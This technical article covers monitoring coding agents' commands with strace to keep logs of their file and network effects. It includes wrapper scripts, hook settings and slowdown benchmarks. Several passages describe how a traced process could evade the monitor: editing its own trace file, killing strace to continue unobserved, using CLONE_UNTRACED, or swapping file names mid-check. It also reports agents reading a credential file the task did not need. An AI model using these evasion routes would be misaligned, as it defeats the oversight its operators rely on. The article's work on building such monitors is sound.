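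Another finding, probably a misreading, was that both of Codex's connections to its model provider used port 65535 instead of the usual 443. Codex's Linux version is a static binary built with the musl C library. When musl looks up a host name, it calls `connect` on a UDP socket with port 65535 to see which local address the kernel would choose. This sends no data. The real connections would be non-blocking and return EINPROGRESS, so grith would have dropped them when it excluded calls with negative results. Printing the socket's protocol and keeping calls that returned EINPROGRESS would have settled the question.

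Repeated program starts can also fill a log. In a later test of five runs per agent, grith's *Codex Asks What Linux It Is Running On 96 Times to Say "ok"* counted 96 starts of `lsb_release`, which prints the name of the Linux distribution, in one Codex session of about ten seconds. An effect log should merge identical starts into one line with a count.

The effect list defined above would have dropped nearly everything grith found interesting, because reading a file changes nothing. Both agents opened `~/.npmrc`, which can hold a login token for the npm package registry, although the task didn't involve publishing a package. That read doesn't matter for undoing changes, but a reviewer worried about stolen credentials may care most about a read of that file followed by a connection to an unknown address. The raw trace already contains the read-only opens, so the reader can keep those that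 match a short list of sensitive paths, such as `~/.npmrc`, `~/.ssh` and `/proc/*/environ`.

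## Running an agent's shell under strace

grith put one strace around each whole agent. To get an effect log for every command, a developer can move strace closer to the commands. Its position determines how easily a reader can tell which command made which change.

### Where to put the tracer

The simplest arrangement is to start a new strace for each command, as the command line in the previous section does. Each command gets its own trace file, so every change recorded in that file was made by that command. This suits agents that start a new shell for each command, as Gemini CLI does.

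Other applications keep one shell open and send it commands through standard input, as Anthropic's sample code for the Bash tool does. Directory changes and shell variables then carry over from one command to the next. A separate `bash -c` for each command would lose them, so strace has to go around the open shell, and one log covers the whole session. That log shows the programs the commands started but not the text of the commands. The application can mark the boundaries itself by sending a line like this before each command:

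```
{ : < /agent-mark/17; } 2>/dev/null
```

To mark command 17 in the log, the shell tries to open `/agent-mark/17`, which doesn't exist, and strace records the failed `openat`. The log reader has to look for these marks before it discards failed calls. It shouldn't assign everything between two marks to the same command, because a server started by command 17 may still be writing files while command 20 runs. It should use the marks only to assign the shell's own calls and its direct children to commands. Every other process belongs to the same command as its parent.

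Running the whole agent under strace also captures changes that don't go through a shell, such as edits by the agent's file tools. The log lists the agent's own process as the writer of these edits, so only the timestamps connect an edit to a particular tool call. Shell commands are easier to identify, because the exec line of each new shell usually contains the command text. The log also includes everything the agent application does for its own purposes, and strace slows all of it down.

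An agent's sessions may also run in a process that strace doesn't follow. Claude Code can host sessions in a detached background service, which may have been running before the user started strace. Setting the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_PROCESS_WRAPPER` makes Claude Code start this service and similar processes through a launcher the user chooses.

For an effect log, running a separate strace for each command is the best default. Tracing the whole agent makes sense when a reviewer also needs to see what the agent's helper programs do.

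### Wrapping commands in existing agents

Claude Code has a setting for wrapping commands. If the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_SHELL_PREFIX` contains the path of a script, Claude Code runs the script for each Bash tool call and passes the command line as a single argument, `$1`. The script has to give that argument to a shell. A wrapper for an effect log could look like this, with `$opts` standing for the filter and output options from the previous section:

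```
#!/bin/bash
dir="$HOME/.effects/${CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID:-other}"
mkdir -p "$dir"
if strace -o /dev/null true 2>/dev/null; then
    log=$(mktemp "$dir/XXXXXXXX")
    exec strace -f -o "$log" $opts bash -c "$1"
fi
date >> "$dir/untraced"
exec bash -c "$1"
```

Claude Code sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID` for its Bash commands, so the wrapper can keep each session's logs together. `mktemp` creates a file that only its owner can read. The test with `true` checks that strace works on this machine, because a missing or forbidden strace would otherwise make every command fail. The two `exec` lines replace the script with strace or bash, so the script doesn't remain as an extra process between Claude Code and the command.

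According to Anthropic, Claude Code applies the prefix not only to the model's commands but also to most hooks (described below), the command that fills its status line, and the commands that start stdio MCP servers, which are helper programs that give the model extra tools. These servers normally run for a whole session, and strace would trace them throughout. For a Bash call, `$1` also contains the environment setup that Claude Code adds around the model's command. Readers of the log should therefore expect some calls from that setup in every trace, and the string limit may cut off the model's command in the exec line.

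A second variable, `CLAUDE_CODE_SHELL`, sets the shell, but it isn't meant for wrappers. It takes the path of a bash or zsh program, and Claude Code ignores any value that doesn't work as one of those shells.

Hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs at fixed points in a session, offer another way to run an agent's commands under strace. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a `PreToolUse` hook runs before a tool call, receives the command as JSON on its standard input, and can block the call. OpenSkillIndex's *Claude Code Hook Capabilities*, a third-party list, adds that such a hook can replace the command through a field called `updatedInput`. A hook could use this field to put strace in front of the command, though anyone relying on it should test it with their own version of Claude Code.

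Hooks are more clearly useful for reading the trace afterwards. Claude Code runs `PostToolUse` hooks after a successful call and `PostToolUseFailure` hooks after a failed one. A log reader needs both, because a command can change files before it fails. Hooks also run for subagents, the helper agents a session can start, and receive the subagent's ID as input. User and project settings can't turn off hooks that an administrator defines in managed settings.

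With Aider, an open-source coding agent, a user can trace commands less directly by pointing the `SHELL` variable at a script that runs bash under strace. When Aider runs in a terminal, it starts the program named in `SHELL` with the options `-i -c` and the command, according to OpenOxide's *Command Execution*, a third-party comparison of several agents' source code. Outside a terminal, Aider uses a Python function that starts `/bin/sh` instead, so the script never runs.

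### Exit status, signals and the parent process

strace passes on a death by signal as well as an exit status. If a signal kills the command, strace kills itself with the same signal. An application that treats a crash differently from an ordinary failure will therefore still work.

strace does change the command's parent. The application starts strace, and strace starts the shell. If the shell asks for its parent's ID, it gets strace's. More importantly, the process ID that the application has is also strace's, so a signal sent to that ID never reaches the shell directly.

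When strace runs a command with `-o`, it blocks signals such as SIGTERM, the ordinary request to end, by default. This protects the log when a user presses Ctrl-C in a terminal. The terminal sends a signal to the whole process group, which includes both strace and the command, so the command ends and strace survives to record how. But if an application starts strace and sends SIGTERM only to that process, both strace and the command keep running. If the application then sends SIGKILL, which no process can block, strace dies, and the kernel detaches the command and lets it continue, according to *ptrace(2)*.

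With `-D`, the process that the application started becomes the shell, and strace runs as the shell's grandchild. The shell is then a direct child of the application, which can signal it directly. `-DD` also puts strace in its own process group, so a signal that ends the command's group leaves strace running to finish the log. `-DDD` puts strace in its own session as well.

`-D` has two disadvantages. First, the kernel reports the shell's exit to the application as soon as strace has received the same report, so the application may start reading the log before strace has written the last line. A log reader should wait for the shell's `+++ exited` or `+++ killed` line. Second, `-D` makes strace a descendant of the shell it traces rather than its ancestor, so it may fail for ordinary users under Yama's default setting.

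### When a command starts a server

Agents often start a development server in the background and then run other commands against it:

```
npm run dev > server.log 2>&1 &
```

When an agent's command starts a server in the background, `strace -f` keeps the command from returning until the server ends, because strace traces the server too and runs until it has no tracees left. Without strace, the shell would exit at once and the agent would get its result. Redirecting the server's output, which is normally enough to let an agent continue, makes no difference.

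The agent's time limit usually ends the wait. In the versions that OpenOxide examined, Codex stopped a command after 10 seconds by default and OpenCode, another open-source agent, after two minutes, while Aider had no limit. Codex reported a timeout as exit status 124, so the model would get a failure status even if the server had started successfully, and the server would probably be gone too. In Claude Code's non-interactive mode, a background command started by the main conversation keeps the whole run open until it exits, and a traced shell whose server never stops would do the same.

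What happens to the server depends on which processes the application signals and whether strace has the option `--kill-on-exit`, which makes the kernel kill every tracee when strace exits:

| Signal from the application | Without `--kill-on-exit` | With `--kill-on-exit` |
|---|---|---|
| SIGTERM to strace only | Server and strace keep running | Server and strace keep running |
| SIGKILL to strace only | Server keeps running, untraced | Server dies |
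| SIGTERM to the process group | Server ends unless it handles the signal; strace finishes the log | Same |
| SIGKILL to the process group | Server and strace die; the log has no exit lines | Same, and tracees that left the group die too |

OpenOxide found that Codex and OpenCode both signal the process group. This matters for builds too, since killing only the shell that runs `make -j8` can leave eight compilers running. But a server can leave the group, for example if the agent starts it with `setsid`. A signal to the group then misses it. Of the methods in the table, only `--kill-on-exit` ends it.

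An interrupt can also leave processes running if the user sets `-I` so that strace reacts to Ctrl-C. *strace(1)* warns that the command's descendants may survive the interrupt and recommends `--kill-on-exit`, which doesn't work when strace attaches to a running process with `-p`. Seccomp-assisted tracing turns on `--kill-on-exit` automatically.

Codex also asks the kernel to send its child SIGTERM if Codex dies. If that child is strace running with `-o`, strace blocks the signal and the command keeps running after the agent is gone. With `-D`, the child is the shell, which receives the signal as intended.

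`-D` is the best option if the server is supposed to outlive the command. The application gets its result when the shell exits, while strace keeps tracing the server and adding to the first command's log. A file the server changes an hour later is therefore still attributed to the right command, but the log reader has to return to the log instead of reading it once and deleting it. An application that reads output until every process has closed the pipe can still hang, because strace may hold a copy of the error stream.

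### sudo, debuggers and leak checkers

Some programs that normally work fail under strace. The most common is probably `sudo`, which runs a command as another user, usually root. Its file has the set-user-ID bit, which tells the kernel to run a program with the rights of the file's owner. The kernel ignores that bit when an unprivileged tracer is attached, because the tracer could otherwise take control of a root process. `sudo` then starts with the user's own rights and exits with an error because it isn't root. The same happens to `su` and `passwd`. Programs that get individual privileges from their file, as `ping` does on some systems, lose those too.

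A model that gets this error may try to repair a working `sudo` installation. The manual's solution is to run strace as root with `-u` and the ordinary user's name, as in `strace -u dev`. strace then starts the command as `dev`, and set-user-ID programs get their proper rights. Installing strace itself set-user-ID also works, but then anyone who can run it can trace every process on the machine, so the manual recommends this only for users who already have full root access.

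Running strace as root also protects the log. Otherwise, strace and the command run as the same user, so the command can edit its own trace file or kill strace and continue unobserved. With `--kill-on-exit`, killing strace also kills the command, but the command can still edit the trace file.

Debuggers fail for a different reason. A thread can have only one tracer, and under `strace -f` every thread already has one. If the agent runs `gdb ./check`, gdb starts the program and tries to trace it, but the kernel returns EPERM. A second strace inside the command and Delve, the usual Go debugger, fail in the same way. Python's `pdb` still works because it runs inside the interpreter and doesn't use ptrace.

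The conflict between strace and leak checkers is easy to miss because leak checkers run as part of ordinary tests. LeakSanitizer, which gcc and clang include in many test builds, looks for memory that a program never released. Just before the program exits, a helper attaches to its threads with ptrace. Under strace this fails, LeakSanitizer reports a fatal error, and a test that would have passed counts as failed. Setting `ASAN_OPTIONS=detect_leaks=0` turns off the leak check in programs built with AddressSanitizer and leaves its other memory checks on.

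A wrapper could skip strace for commands that contain `sudo` or `gdb`, but it would miss build scripts that start them. It is safer to trace everything, check the log for failures of these programs, and rerun the command without strace if necessary. This works only if the command is safe to repeat.

### Containers and sandboxes

Before strace can trace anything, the kernel has to allow it. On systems with Yama, the file `/proc/sys/kernel/yama/ptrace_scope` contains one of four values:

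| Value | Can strace trace a command it starts? |
|---|---|
| 0 | Yes |
| 1 (default) | Yes |
| 2 | Only with the CAP_SYS_PTRACE capability |
| 3 | No, and nobody can change the value until the next boot |

Linux divides root's power into separate privileges, and one of them, CAP_SYS_PTRACE, lets a process trace programs it doesn't own. Containers share their host's kernel, so the host's ptrace setting also applies inside them, and an agent in a container normally can't change it.

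Docker's default seccomp profile also blocks some system calls in every container. On kernels older than 4.8 it blocks `ptrace`, because a tracer could use it to get around the filter. Since version 19.03, Docker has allowed `ptrace` on kernels 4.8 and newer, so strace can usually trace the commands it starts in a current Docker container without extra rights. Adding `--cap-add=SYS_PTRACE` to `docker run` helps on older systems, but it also gives programs in the container more power over each other. Hosting services may apply stricter profiles, and the quickest check is to run `strace -o /dev/null true` in the container.

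Many agents also run their commands in a sandbox. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, but not its file tools, MCP servers or hooks. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, a program that gives a command its own restricted view of the file system. strace can run inside or outside the sandbox.

If strace runs inside the sandbox, it traces only the command, and file names in the trace refer to the same files for the log reader as for the command, provided the reader also runs inside. But strace must then write its log somewhere the sandbox allows, and the command can usually write there too. The sandbox may also have a seccomp filter that forbids `ptrace`.

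If strace runs outside the sandbox, it can write its log to a directory that the command can't reach. The trace then begins with bubblewrap's mounts and other setup. Process IDs in the trace may differ from those the command sees, and a path such as `/tmp/out` may refer to a private directory that doesn't exist outside the sandbox. If bubblewrap has the set-user-ID bit, as on some older systems, it will fail under an unprivileged strace just as `sudo` does.

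When bubblewrap uses a user namespace, which gives the sandbox its own set of users and privileges, permissions rarely prevent tracing from outside the sandbox, because the user who created the namespace has all capabilities over the processes in it, including CAP_SYS_PTRACE. *ptrace(2)* describes this as a weakness, because programs inside the sandbox lose the protection of Yama's values 1 and 2.

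### When there is no access to the host

A developer who controls the machine can record system calls inside the kernel, for example with eBPF. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, prefer that method and rate ptrace poor on efficiency, how much it can observe, and resistance to attack. But they write that ptrace is the only way to capture such data in restricted environments without access to the host, such as serverless containers. They cite Alastor, which runs strace in such containers.

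The claim matters because many hosted agents work in this kind of container, but "only" is too strong. The same study describes a second user-space method, which compares snapshots of the file system, and preloaded libraries don't need access to the host either. Snapshots miss network connections and don't record which program made a change, and preloading misses static binaries. Linux can also pass chosen system calls to a supervising process through seccomp, without root, but the supervisor doesn't learn the result of a call it lets the kernel carry out. For an effect log that covers every program in the command and includes results, ptrace is the most practical choice in such a container.

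The study's low rating for observation matters less here than in security monitoring, its subject. The rating refers to kernel internals, threads and network packets. An effect log doesn't need kernel internals or network packets, and `strace -f` follows threads.

The rating for resistance to attack is more serious, although one of the study's two arguments doesn't apply to commands that strace starts. Houssel and colleagues point out that a process can have only one tracer, so a malicious process can keep others out, for instance by making its parent its tracer. This blocks a tracer that attaches later, but `strace -f` is already tracing the process before it runs its first instruction. A program written to escape tracing would more likely create a child with the CLONE_UNTRACED flag.

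The study's other argument, that a program can switch a file name between the tracer's read and the kernel's, does apply. By its count, 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 take at least one pointer to the program's memory. Of these, 96 take a pointer to a file name or file handle, and eight take a pointer to a network address. Moving from strace to eBPF doesn't necessarily solve this, because eBPF programs that run at the entry to a system call have the same weakness. The study found stronger protection only in eBPF programs attached to the kernel's security checks, which run after the kernel has made its own copy of the arguments. Loading these programs normally requires privileges on the host.

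## What each stop costs

strace slows a command mainly by stopping and restarting its threads. Without a tracer, a simple system call takes well under a microsecond. *SysComb* (2026), a paper on filtering system calls inside the kernel, reports 0.166 microseconds for `getpid`, which does little more than return a number. Under strace, the same call also has to wait through two syscall stops.

### A model of the added time

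Each stop causes two context switches, one to strace and one back to the traced thread. In each switch, the processor saves the registers of one and loads the registers and memory map of the other. A system call causes two stops, so it adds four context switches (Chaignon 2020, *strace –seccomp-bpf*). strace also makes about three system calls of its own at each stop, to wait for the thread (`waitpid`), request the call's details and restart the thread. strace therefore makes about six system calls for one `rename` by `sed`, before it reads any file names.

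If strace prints the call, it takes extra time to copy the call's data, decode it and write the log line. A new process also adds a few event stops.

Together, these costs give an estimate:

```
added time = 2 × N × s  +  M × d  +  P × f
```

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| N | All system calls in the command tree | 2,000,000 |
| s | Time for one stop | 5 microseconds |
| M | Calls that strace prints | 50,000 |
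| d | Time to decode and print one call | 3 microseconds |
| P | Processes started | 1,000 |
| f | Time to attach to one new process | 50 microseconds |

The example values are assumed, not measured. With them, the stops add 2 × 2,000,000 × 5 microseconds, or 20 seconds. Printing adds 0.15 seconds, and attaching to processes adds 0.05 seconds.

Most of the overhead of tracing a new program is in the first term, because N already includes the dozens of calls that a typical program makes to load its shared libraries. This is why the last term is small even for a build that starts a thousand programs. N excludes most requests for the current time, because the C library can usually get the time from memory that the kernel shares with every process.

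For a program that runs one thread at a time, the slowdown factor is roughly 1 + 2 × r × s, where r is the number of system calls the program makes per second without tracing. At 5 microseconds a stop:

| Calls per second | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 11 |

A program that mostly computes hardly slows down, while one that checks thousands of small files may take twice as long. If the example command made 5,000 calls in total, the stops would add about 50 milliseconds, a negligible delay for an agent.

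### Why `-e trace=` saves little

The `-e trace=` option lowers M but not N, because strace stops a thread at every call regardless of what the option selects. In the example, the model gives about 26 seconds if strace prints all 2,000,000 calls, 20.2 seconds if it prints only 50,000, and 20 seconds if it prints none.

To lower the number of stops, the kernel has to decide which calls stop the thread, which is what a seccomp filter does.

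### Microbenchmarks

A microbenchmark repeats one small operation many times to measure its cost. The best-known one for strace comes from Brendan Gregg (2014), in *strace Wow Much Syscall*. Gregg, who writes books on system performance, ran this command with and without strace:

```
dd if=/dev/zero of=/dev/null bs=1 count=500k
```

Gregg tested strace on a `dd` command that copied 512,000 bytes, one at a time, from a device that supplies zeros to one that discards everything. Each byte takes a `read` and a `write`, so the copy made about 1,024,000 system calls. Gregg told strace to print only `accept`, which `dd` never calls, so nearly all the added time came from the stops. The copy took 0.104 seconds without strace and 45.96 seconds with it, 442 times as long. Gregg called this a worst case because `dd` makes system calls as fast as it can.

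Syromiatnikov and Levin (2020), who both work on strace, repeated the test on several machines for *strace: fight for performance*, a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM. The last column of the table below is the added time per call, and a single stop takes half of that.

| Machine | Alone | Under strace | Slowdown factor | Added per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not named (Gregg, 2014) | 0.104 s | 45.96 s | 442 | 45 µs |
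| Intel i7-3960X | 0.128 s | 17.53 s | 137 | 17 µs |
| Intel i7-3960X with security patches | 0.541 s | 20.21 s | 37 | 19 µs |
| IBM POWER9 | 0.480 s | 18.09 s | 38 | 17 µs |
| IBM z12 mainframe | 0.221 s | 6.59 s | 30 | 6 µs |
| Broadcom BCM2835 (ARM) | 0.732 s | 42.33 s | 58 | 41 µs |
| Cavium Octeon CN5020 (MIPS) | 1.751 s | 66.66 s | 38 | 63 µs |

The two Intel rows show why the slowdown factor can mislead. The patches protect against attacks that read secrets through side effects of the processor's design, and they slow every entry to the kernel. They made the untraced `dd` run take four times as long but added only 2.7 seconds to the traced run, so the slowdown factor fell from 137 to 37 even though tracing added slightly more time than before. The added time per call is a better guide to how much time tracing will add to another program on the same machine.

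In January 2023, *bpftrace vs. strace* (2023) compared strace with bpftrace, a tracing tool based on eBPF. The test program started four threads, each of which called `stat` on `/tmp` a million times. (The post's text gives 100,000, but the command and both tools' counts show a million.) The post doesn't describe the machine. The averages of three runs were:

| | Elapsed time |
|---|---|
| Untraced | 0.98 s |
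| bpftrace, counting the calls | 1.18 s |
| `strace -c`, counting the calls | 49.4 s |

With `-c`, strace prints only a summary at the end, so nearly all of its time again went into stops, at about 12 microseconds per call, or 6 per stop. bpftrace was much faster because it counted the calls in the kernel and never switched to another process. But counting is the easiest job for such a tool, and an effect log needs the file names and results of individual calls.

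Two research papers give similar figures for ptrace outside strace. *The Endokernel* (2021) reports about 20 microseconds per intercepted call for a ptrace-based technique. In the `getpid` test in *SysComb* (August 2026), the methods that switch to a monitoring process, including ptrace, took 2.7 to 12.0 microseconds per call. If the ptrace tracer stopped each call twice, each stop took at most 6 microseconds.

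The assumed 5 microseconds is therefore at the low end of these results. At the patched Intel machine's 9.6 microseconds per stop, the example's stops would add 38 seconds instead of 20. When a user asked on strace's mailing list how much strace slows a program, McGrath (2003, *Is strace itself impact the running application?*) replied that the way to find out was to time the program. A developer can also measure s by running the `dd` command with and without `strace -e trace=accept` and dividing the difference in run time by the 2,048,000 stops. Running a command once under `strace -f -c` gives its N.

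### One tracer, many processes

One strace process handles every stop in the command tree, so it can become a bottleneck. At 5 microseconds a stop and two stops per system call, it can handle at most about 100,000 calls per second, however many processor cores the machine has. Eight compilers trying to make 20,000 calls per second each would need 160,000, so some would always be waiting for strace.

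The 2023 test shows such a queue. Each of the four threads took 49.4 seconds to make a million calls, or about 49 microseconds per call, although strace needed only 12 microseconds to handle one. Each thread spent the rest of the time waiting while strace handled calls from the other three.

For a parallel program, 2 × N × s is roughly the total time strace is busy, and the elapsed time may grow by less. Suppose that the 2,000,000 calls come from a build with eight equal jobs:

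- If the jobs never had to queue, each would bear an eighth of the 20 seconds, and the build would take 2.5 seconds longer.
- strace still needs about 20 seconds to get through all the stops, so the build can't finish faster than that.

A build that normally takes 10 seconds would therefore take at least 20. One that normally takes two minutes makes only about 17,000 calls per second, which strace can keep up with, so it might take a few seconds longer. Real builds fall between these estimates because their calls come in bursts, such as when several compilers start together and search for header files. While strace is busy, it also uses a core that a compiler could have used.

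Valasiadis (2023) raised the problem on strace's mailing list, in *strace's performance overhead on multithreaded processes*. He was working on build-recorder, a ptrace-based tool that records which files a build depends on, and had an experimental version that spread the tracing over several threads. He wrote that strace made worse use of the processor than this version did, but he gave no timings and said he had not studied all of strace's source.

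Tracing is hard to spread across threads because the kernel accepts ptrace requests for a process only from the thread tracing it, and every new child gets its parent's tracer. A process tree that starts with one tracer thread therefore stays with it unless the tool hands some processes to other threads. Running a separate strace for each agent command gives concurrent commands separate queues, but the processes within a single `make -j8` still share one.

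Older versions of strace handled whichever stop `waitpid` returned first, so threads that made calls constantly could keep others waiting indefinitely. A user reported this to Red Hat in 2008, and Red Hat carried its own fix for about ten years before strace 5.0 included one in March 2019. strace now collects all the waiting stops before handling any, so every stopped thread gets a turn. Syromiatnikov and Levin tested the change with threads that did nothing but make system calls. Without the fix, strace took 1 minute 41 seconds to finish the test with six threads, and with it, strace finished with 610 threads in 16.5 seconds.

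### What strace's developers have saved

Developers have made strace faster mostly by reducing the number of requests it makes at each stop. The biggest single gain for printed calls came in 2012. Until then, strace copied all data from a tracee with PTRACE_PEEKDATA. Vlasenko (2012), in *[PATCH/RFC] strace*, showed that on a 32-bit system, strace needed 24 requests to read the result of one `fstat` call, which returns a file's size, owner and other details. Vlasenko switched strace to `process_vm_readv`, which needs only one request.

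Vlasenko then timed `ls -l /usr/lib` under strace three times with each version. The runs took 0.343 to 0.389 seconds before the change and 0.257 to 0.275 seconds after it, about 30% less. `ls -l` benefits more than most commands because it requests details for every file. The change would speed up an effect log less, since the log mostly needs file names, and a short name takes only a few machine words.

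Syromiatnikov and Levin list several smaller changes:

- Reading the registers together. strace once made six requests to get the number and arguments of a typical call on a 64-bit Intel machine. Since 2013 it has used one request that returns all the registers, and newer kernels offer PTRACE_GET_SYSCALL_INFO instead.
- Skipping the exit details of calls it won't print. An unprinted call used to take four ptrace requests: one to read the registers and one to restart the thread, at both entry and exit. Since 2017, strace has left out the second read, which saves up to 25% of the requests when a filter is in use.
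- Keeping copies of memory. Since 2019, strace has fetched a whole page of the tracee's memory (usually 4,096 bytes) when the data it needs lies within one page, and kept up to two pages in case it needs more from them.
- Finding tracees faster. At every stop, strace has to look up its record of the thread that stopped, and in 2016 it gained a cache for these lookups.

Little of the time spent tracing goes to strace's own code, as the timings for the 2016 lookup cache show. In a test with printing turned off, the cache cut the processor time spent in strace's code from 5.5 to 1.3 seconds. Kernel processor time fell only from 104.9 to 102.8 seconds, and elapsed time fell by 6%, from 122 to 115 seconds. Even if strace's own code had taken no time, the test would have been barely faster. On a whole build, strace 5.4 was about a tenth faster than version 4.6 from years earlier.

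In 2014, Gregg thought strace might one day become a front end for lower-overhead tracing, in which the kernel writes events to a buffer and lets the program continue. Syromiatnikov and Levin considered this a distant possibility, because such systems drop events when the buffer fills, and strace would need a system that pauses the program instead. An effect log that drops an event could lose its only record of a deleted file.

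### Does Gregg's warning apply to an agent's commands?

Gregg wrote that he wouldn't run strace in production "without seriously considering the consequences". A server that suddenly becomes many times slower can miss its deadlines, and another system may then treat it as failed and replace it. He also described bugs in earlier versions of strace that could leave a program frozen. He made an exception for programs that were already broken and for test environments where speed doesn't matter.

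Most commands that a coding agent runs fit the exception for test environments. No customer is waiting for `make test` to finish, and if strace froze a command, the application could kill it and run it again. The harm is usually the extra time and what the user pays for the machine during it. The warning applies in full if the agent works on a production server, for example to restart a live service. A service started from a traced shell is slow for as long as strace follows it.

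Tracing can slow commands enough to exceed time limits, even on a developer's own machine. Under strace, a command that normally takes 8 seconds may exceed an agent's 10-second limit, and a test that expects a reply within 100 milliseconds may fail when it would otherwise pass. The model would then get a failure that its code change didn't cause.

Tracing also distorts performance measurements, which matters when an agent's task is to make a program faster. Suppose version A takes 2.0 seconds and makes 10,000 system calls, while version B takes 1.5 seconds and makes 200,000. If strace adds 10 microseconds per call, A takes 2.1 seconds under strace and B takes 3.5. An agent that compared the two under strace would keep A, the slower version, so benchmark commands should run without it.

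## Measured slowdown on builds and test suites

Compilers and test programs spend far more of their time computing than `dd` does, so strace slows them less. In the published timings, builds took two to three times as long under strace.

### Two builds from 2020

Chaignon timed a build of the Linux kernel for a talk at FOSDEM in February 2020. He ran `make` with one job per processor core, ran `make clean`, and built the kernel again under `strace -f -e connect`. The build took 12 minutes 27 seconds on its own and 24 minutes 54 seconds under strace, twice as long. A kernel build rarely calls `connect`, so strace printed very little, and almost all of the extra time came from ptrace stops.

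The factor could easily be higher on another machine. In his blog post *Introducing strace --seccomp-bpf* (2019), Chaignon wrote that disk writes limited his kernel build. strace doesn't slow the disk, so a build that spends less time waiting for the disk would probably slow down by a larger factor. The order of the runs may also have lowered the factor. If the source files weren't in memory yet, the untraced build had to read them from disk, and the traced build then read them from memory. The slides show one run of each kind and don't name the machine.

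At the same conference, Syromiatnikov and Levin presented timings for a build of strace itself. It took 39.8 seconds untraced and 110.3 seconds under strace 5.4, a factor of 2.77. With strace 4.6 the factor was 3.06. Their slides don't include the machine or the strace options for this test. These factors may be higher partly because strace is a much smaller project. Compiling each C file requires a fixed number of program starts and header lookups, which take up a larger share of the compile time when the file is short.

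### Five tools on eighteen kinds of work

The most systematic measurements come from Grayson and colleagues, who wanted to know which tools can record how a scientific result came about without slowing the work too much. They searched the literature and found 45 such tools. Fifteen met their criteria, they got nine of these running, and five worked on every benchmark:

- strace, which they set to record calls on files, processes and sockets but not `read`, `write`, `send` or `recv`. That is close to the filter for an effect log.
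- fsatrace, the preloaded library described earlier.
- rr, which records the result of every system call so that a debugger can replay the run.
- ReproZip and CARE, which also copy the files a program uses, so that someone can repeat the run on another machine.

All the tools except fsatrace use ptrace. The test machine had an Intel Core i7-1165G7 processor, 16 GB of memory, a fast solid-state disk and Linux 6.1.64. Grayson and colleagues ran every tool on every benchmark three times, in random order, and compared each program's mean elapsed time with and without the tool. They confined each program to one processor core and looped short programs for about three seconds. They changed benchmarks that needed the internet to use local data.

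They reported the added time as a percentage. Converted to slowdown factors, the results are:

| Kind of work | fsatrace | CARE | strace | rr | ReproZip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching gene sequences (BLAST) | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.93 | 1.08 |
| Numerical programs (SPLASH-3) | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.49 | 1.75 |
| Compiling packages with Spack | 0.99 | 2.19 | 2.11 | 6.62 | 4.59 |
| Compiling with gcc | 1.04 | 2.36 | 3.06 | 4.21 | 4.44 |
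| Typesetting with LaTeX | 1.07 | 1.72 | 1.40 | 1.23 | 3.88 |
| Data science notebooks | 1.04 | 1.15 | 1.32 | 1.20 | 2.74 |
| Data science in Python | 1.05 | 1.85 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 4.46 |
| FTP transfers | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| HTTP clients | 0.77 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 2.65 | 3.48 |
| HTTP servers under load | 1.05 | 2.35 | 5.14 | 13.61 | 8.24 |
| Kernel microbenchmarks (lmbench) | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
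| Many small files (Postmark) | 1.02 | 3.31 | 7.50 | 3.59 | 18.33 |
| Creating tar archives | 1.00 | 1.75 | 2.13 | 2.79 | 2.40 |
| Unpacking tar archives | 1.04 | 1.44 | 2.14 | 2.95 | 2.49 |
| Short utility programs | 1.17 | 2.18 | 3.80 | 14.78 | 7.97 |
| Commands built into bash | 1.05 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 5.26 | 30.33 |
| Version control checkouts | 1.05 | 1.71 | 2.60 | 2.77 | 5.28 |
| Copying files with `cp` | 1.37 | 7.41 | 4.80 | 3.32 | 58.91 |
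| Published total | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.66 | 2.46 | 2.93 |

In the two compiling rows, strace slowed the work by factors of 2.11 and 3.06, similar to the builds from 2020. Across the table, its slowdown ranges from 1.02 times for BLAST, which mostly computes, to 7.50 times for Postmark, which imitates a server that handles many small files.

Among short commands, strace slowed those that start a new program more than those that don't. Utilities such as GNU `hello`, which prints a greeting and exits, spend most of their run loading the program and its libraries, and they took 3.8 times as long under strace. Commands such as `cd` and `echo`, which bash carries out itself, took only 1.2 times as long.

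Small differences in the table mean little because three runs leave a lot of noise. For example, the table shows HTTP clients running 23% faster under fsatrace, which can't be a real effect. The article also gives two different figures for fsatrace on `cp`, 45% in the text and 37% in the table.

The factor of 1.03 in the lmbench row looks wrong for a different reason. Many lmbench tests repeat one kernel operation, such as opening and closing a file, and strace should slow those many times over, as it did `dd`. Unless the user fixes the number of repetitions, lmbench sets it based on the measured speed, so a slowed test does less work in about the same time. Grayson and colleagues warn readers about this, but the low factor suggests that it may have happened in their own runs.

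The published total of 1.66, the figure most likely to end up in a summary, is lower than the geometric mean of strace's eighteen rows, which is about 2.04. This is probably because the total counts every program separately, which gives a lot of weight to the 19 lmbench tests and the ten numerical programs. For a coding agent, the rows for compiling, checkouts and utilities are a better guide than either average.

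Unlike an agent's builds, the study also used a single core, so strace and the traced program had to take turns on it. The study therefore did not measure the delay when several compilers wait for one strace process. Chaignon's kernel build ran in parallel, so its slowdown includes that delay.

The results also show how rough the model in the previous section is. At 5 microseconds per stop, a compile would have to make about 200,000 system calls per second to slow down by a factor of 3.06. That is a lot for a compiler, so each stop on this machine probably took longer. Grayson and colleagues looked for simple relationships of this kind across all five tools and found few. Their benchmarks fell into 14 groups, more than the 12 features, such as the rate of file calls, that they had used to describe each benchmark. The model is good enough to distinguish a delay of milliseconds from one of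 minutes, but not to predict a build time.

Grayson and colleagues concluded that only fsatrace was fast enough to leave on all the time, for example by starting a user's login shell inside it. Logging the effects of every agent command also requires tracing that is always on. The slowdown matters less for an agent's short commands, where even a factor of 4 adds only milliseconds, than for its builds and installs.

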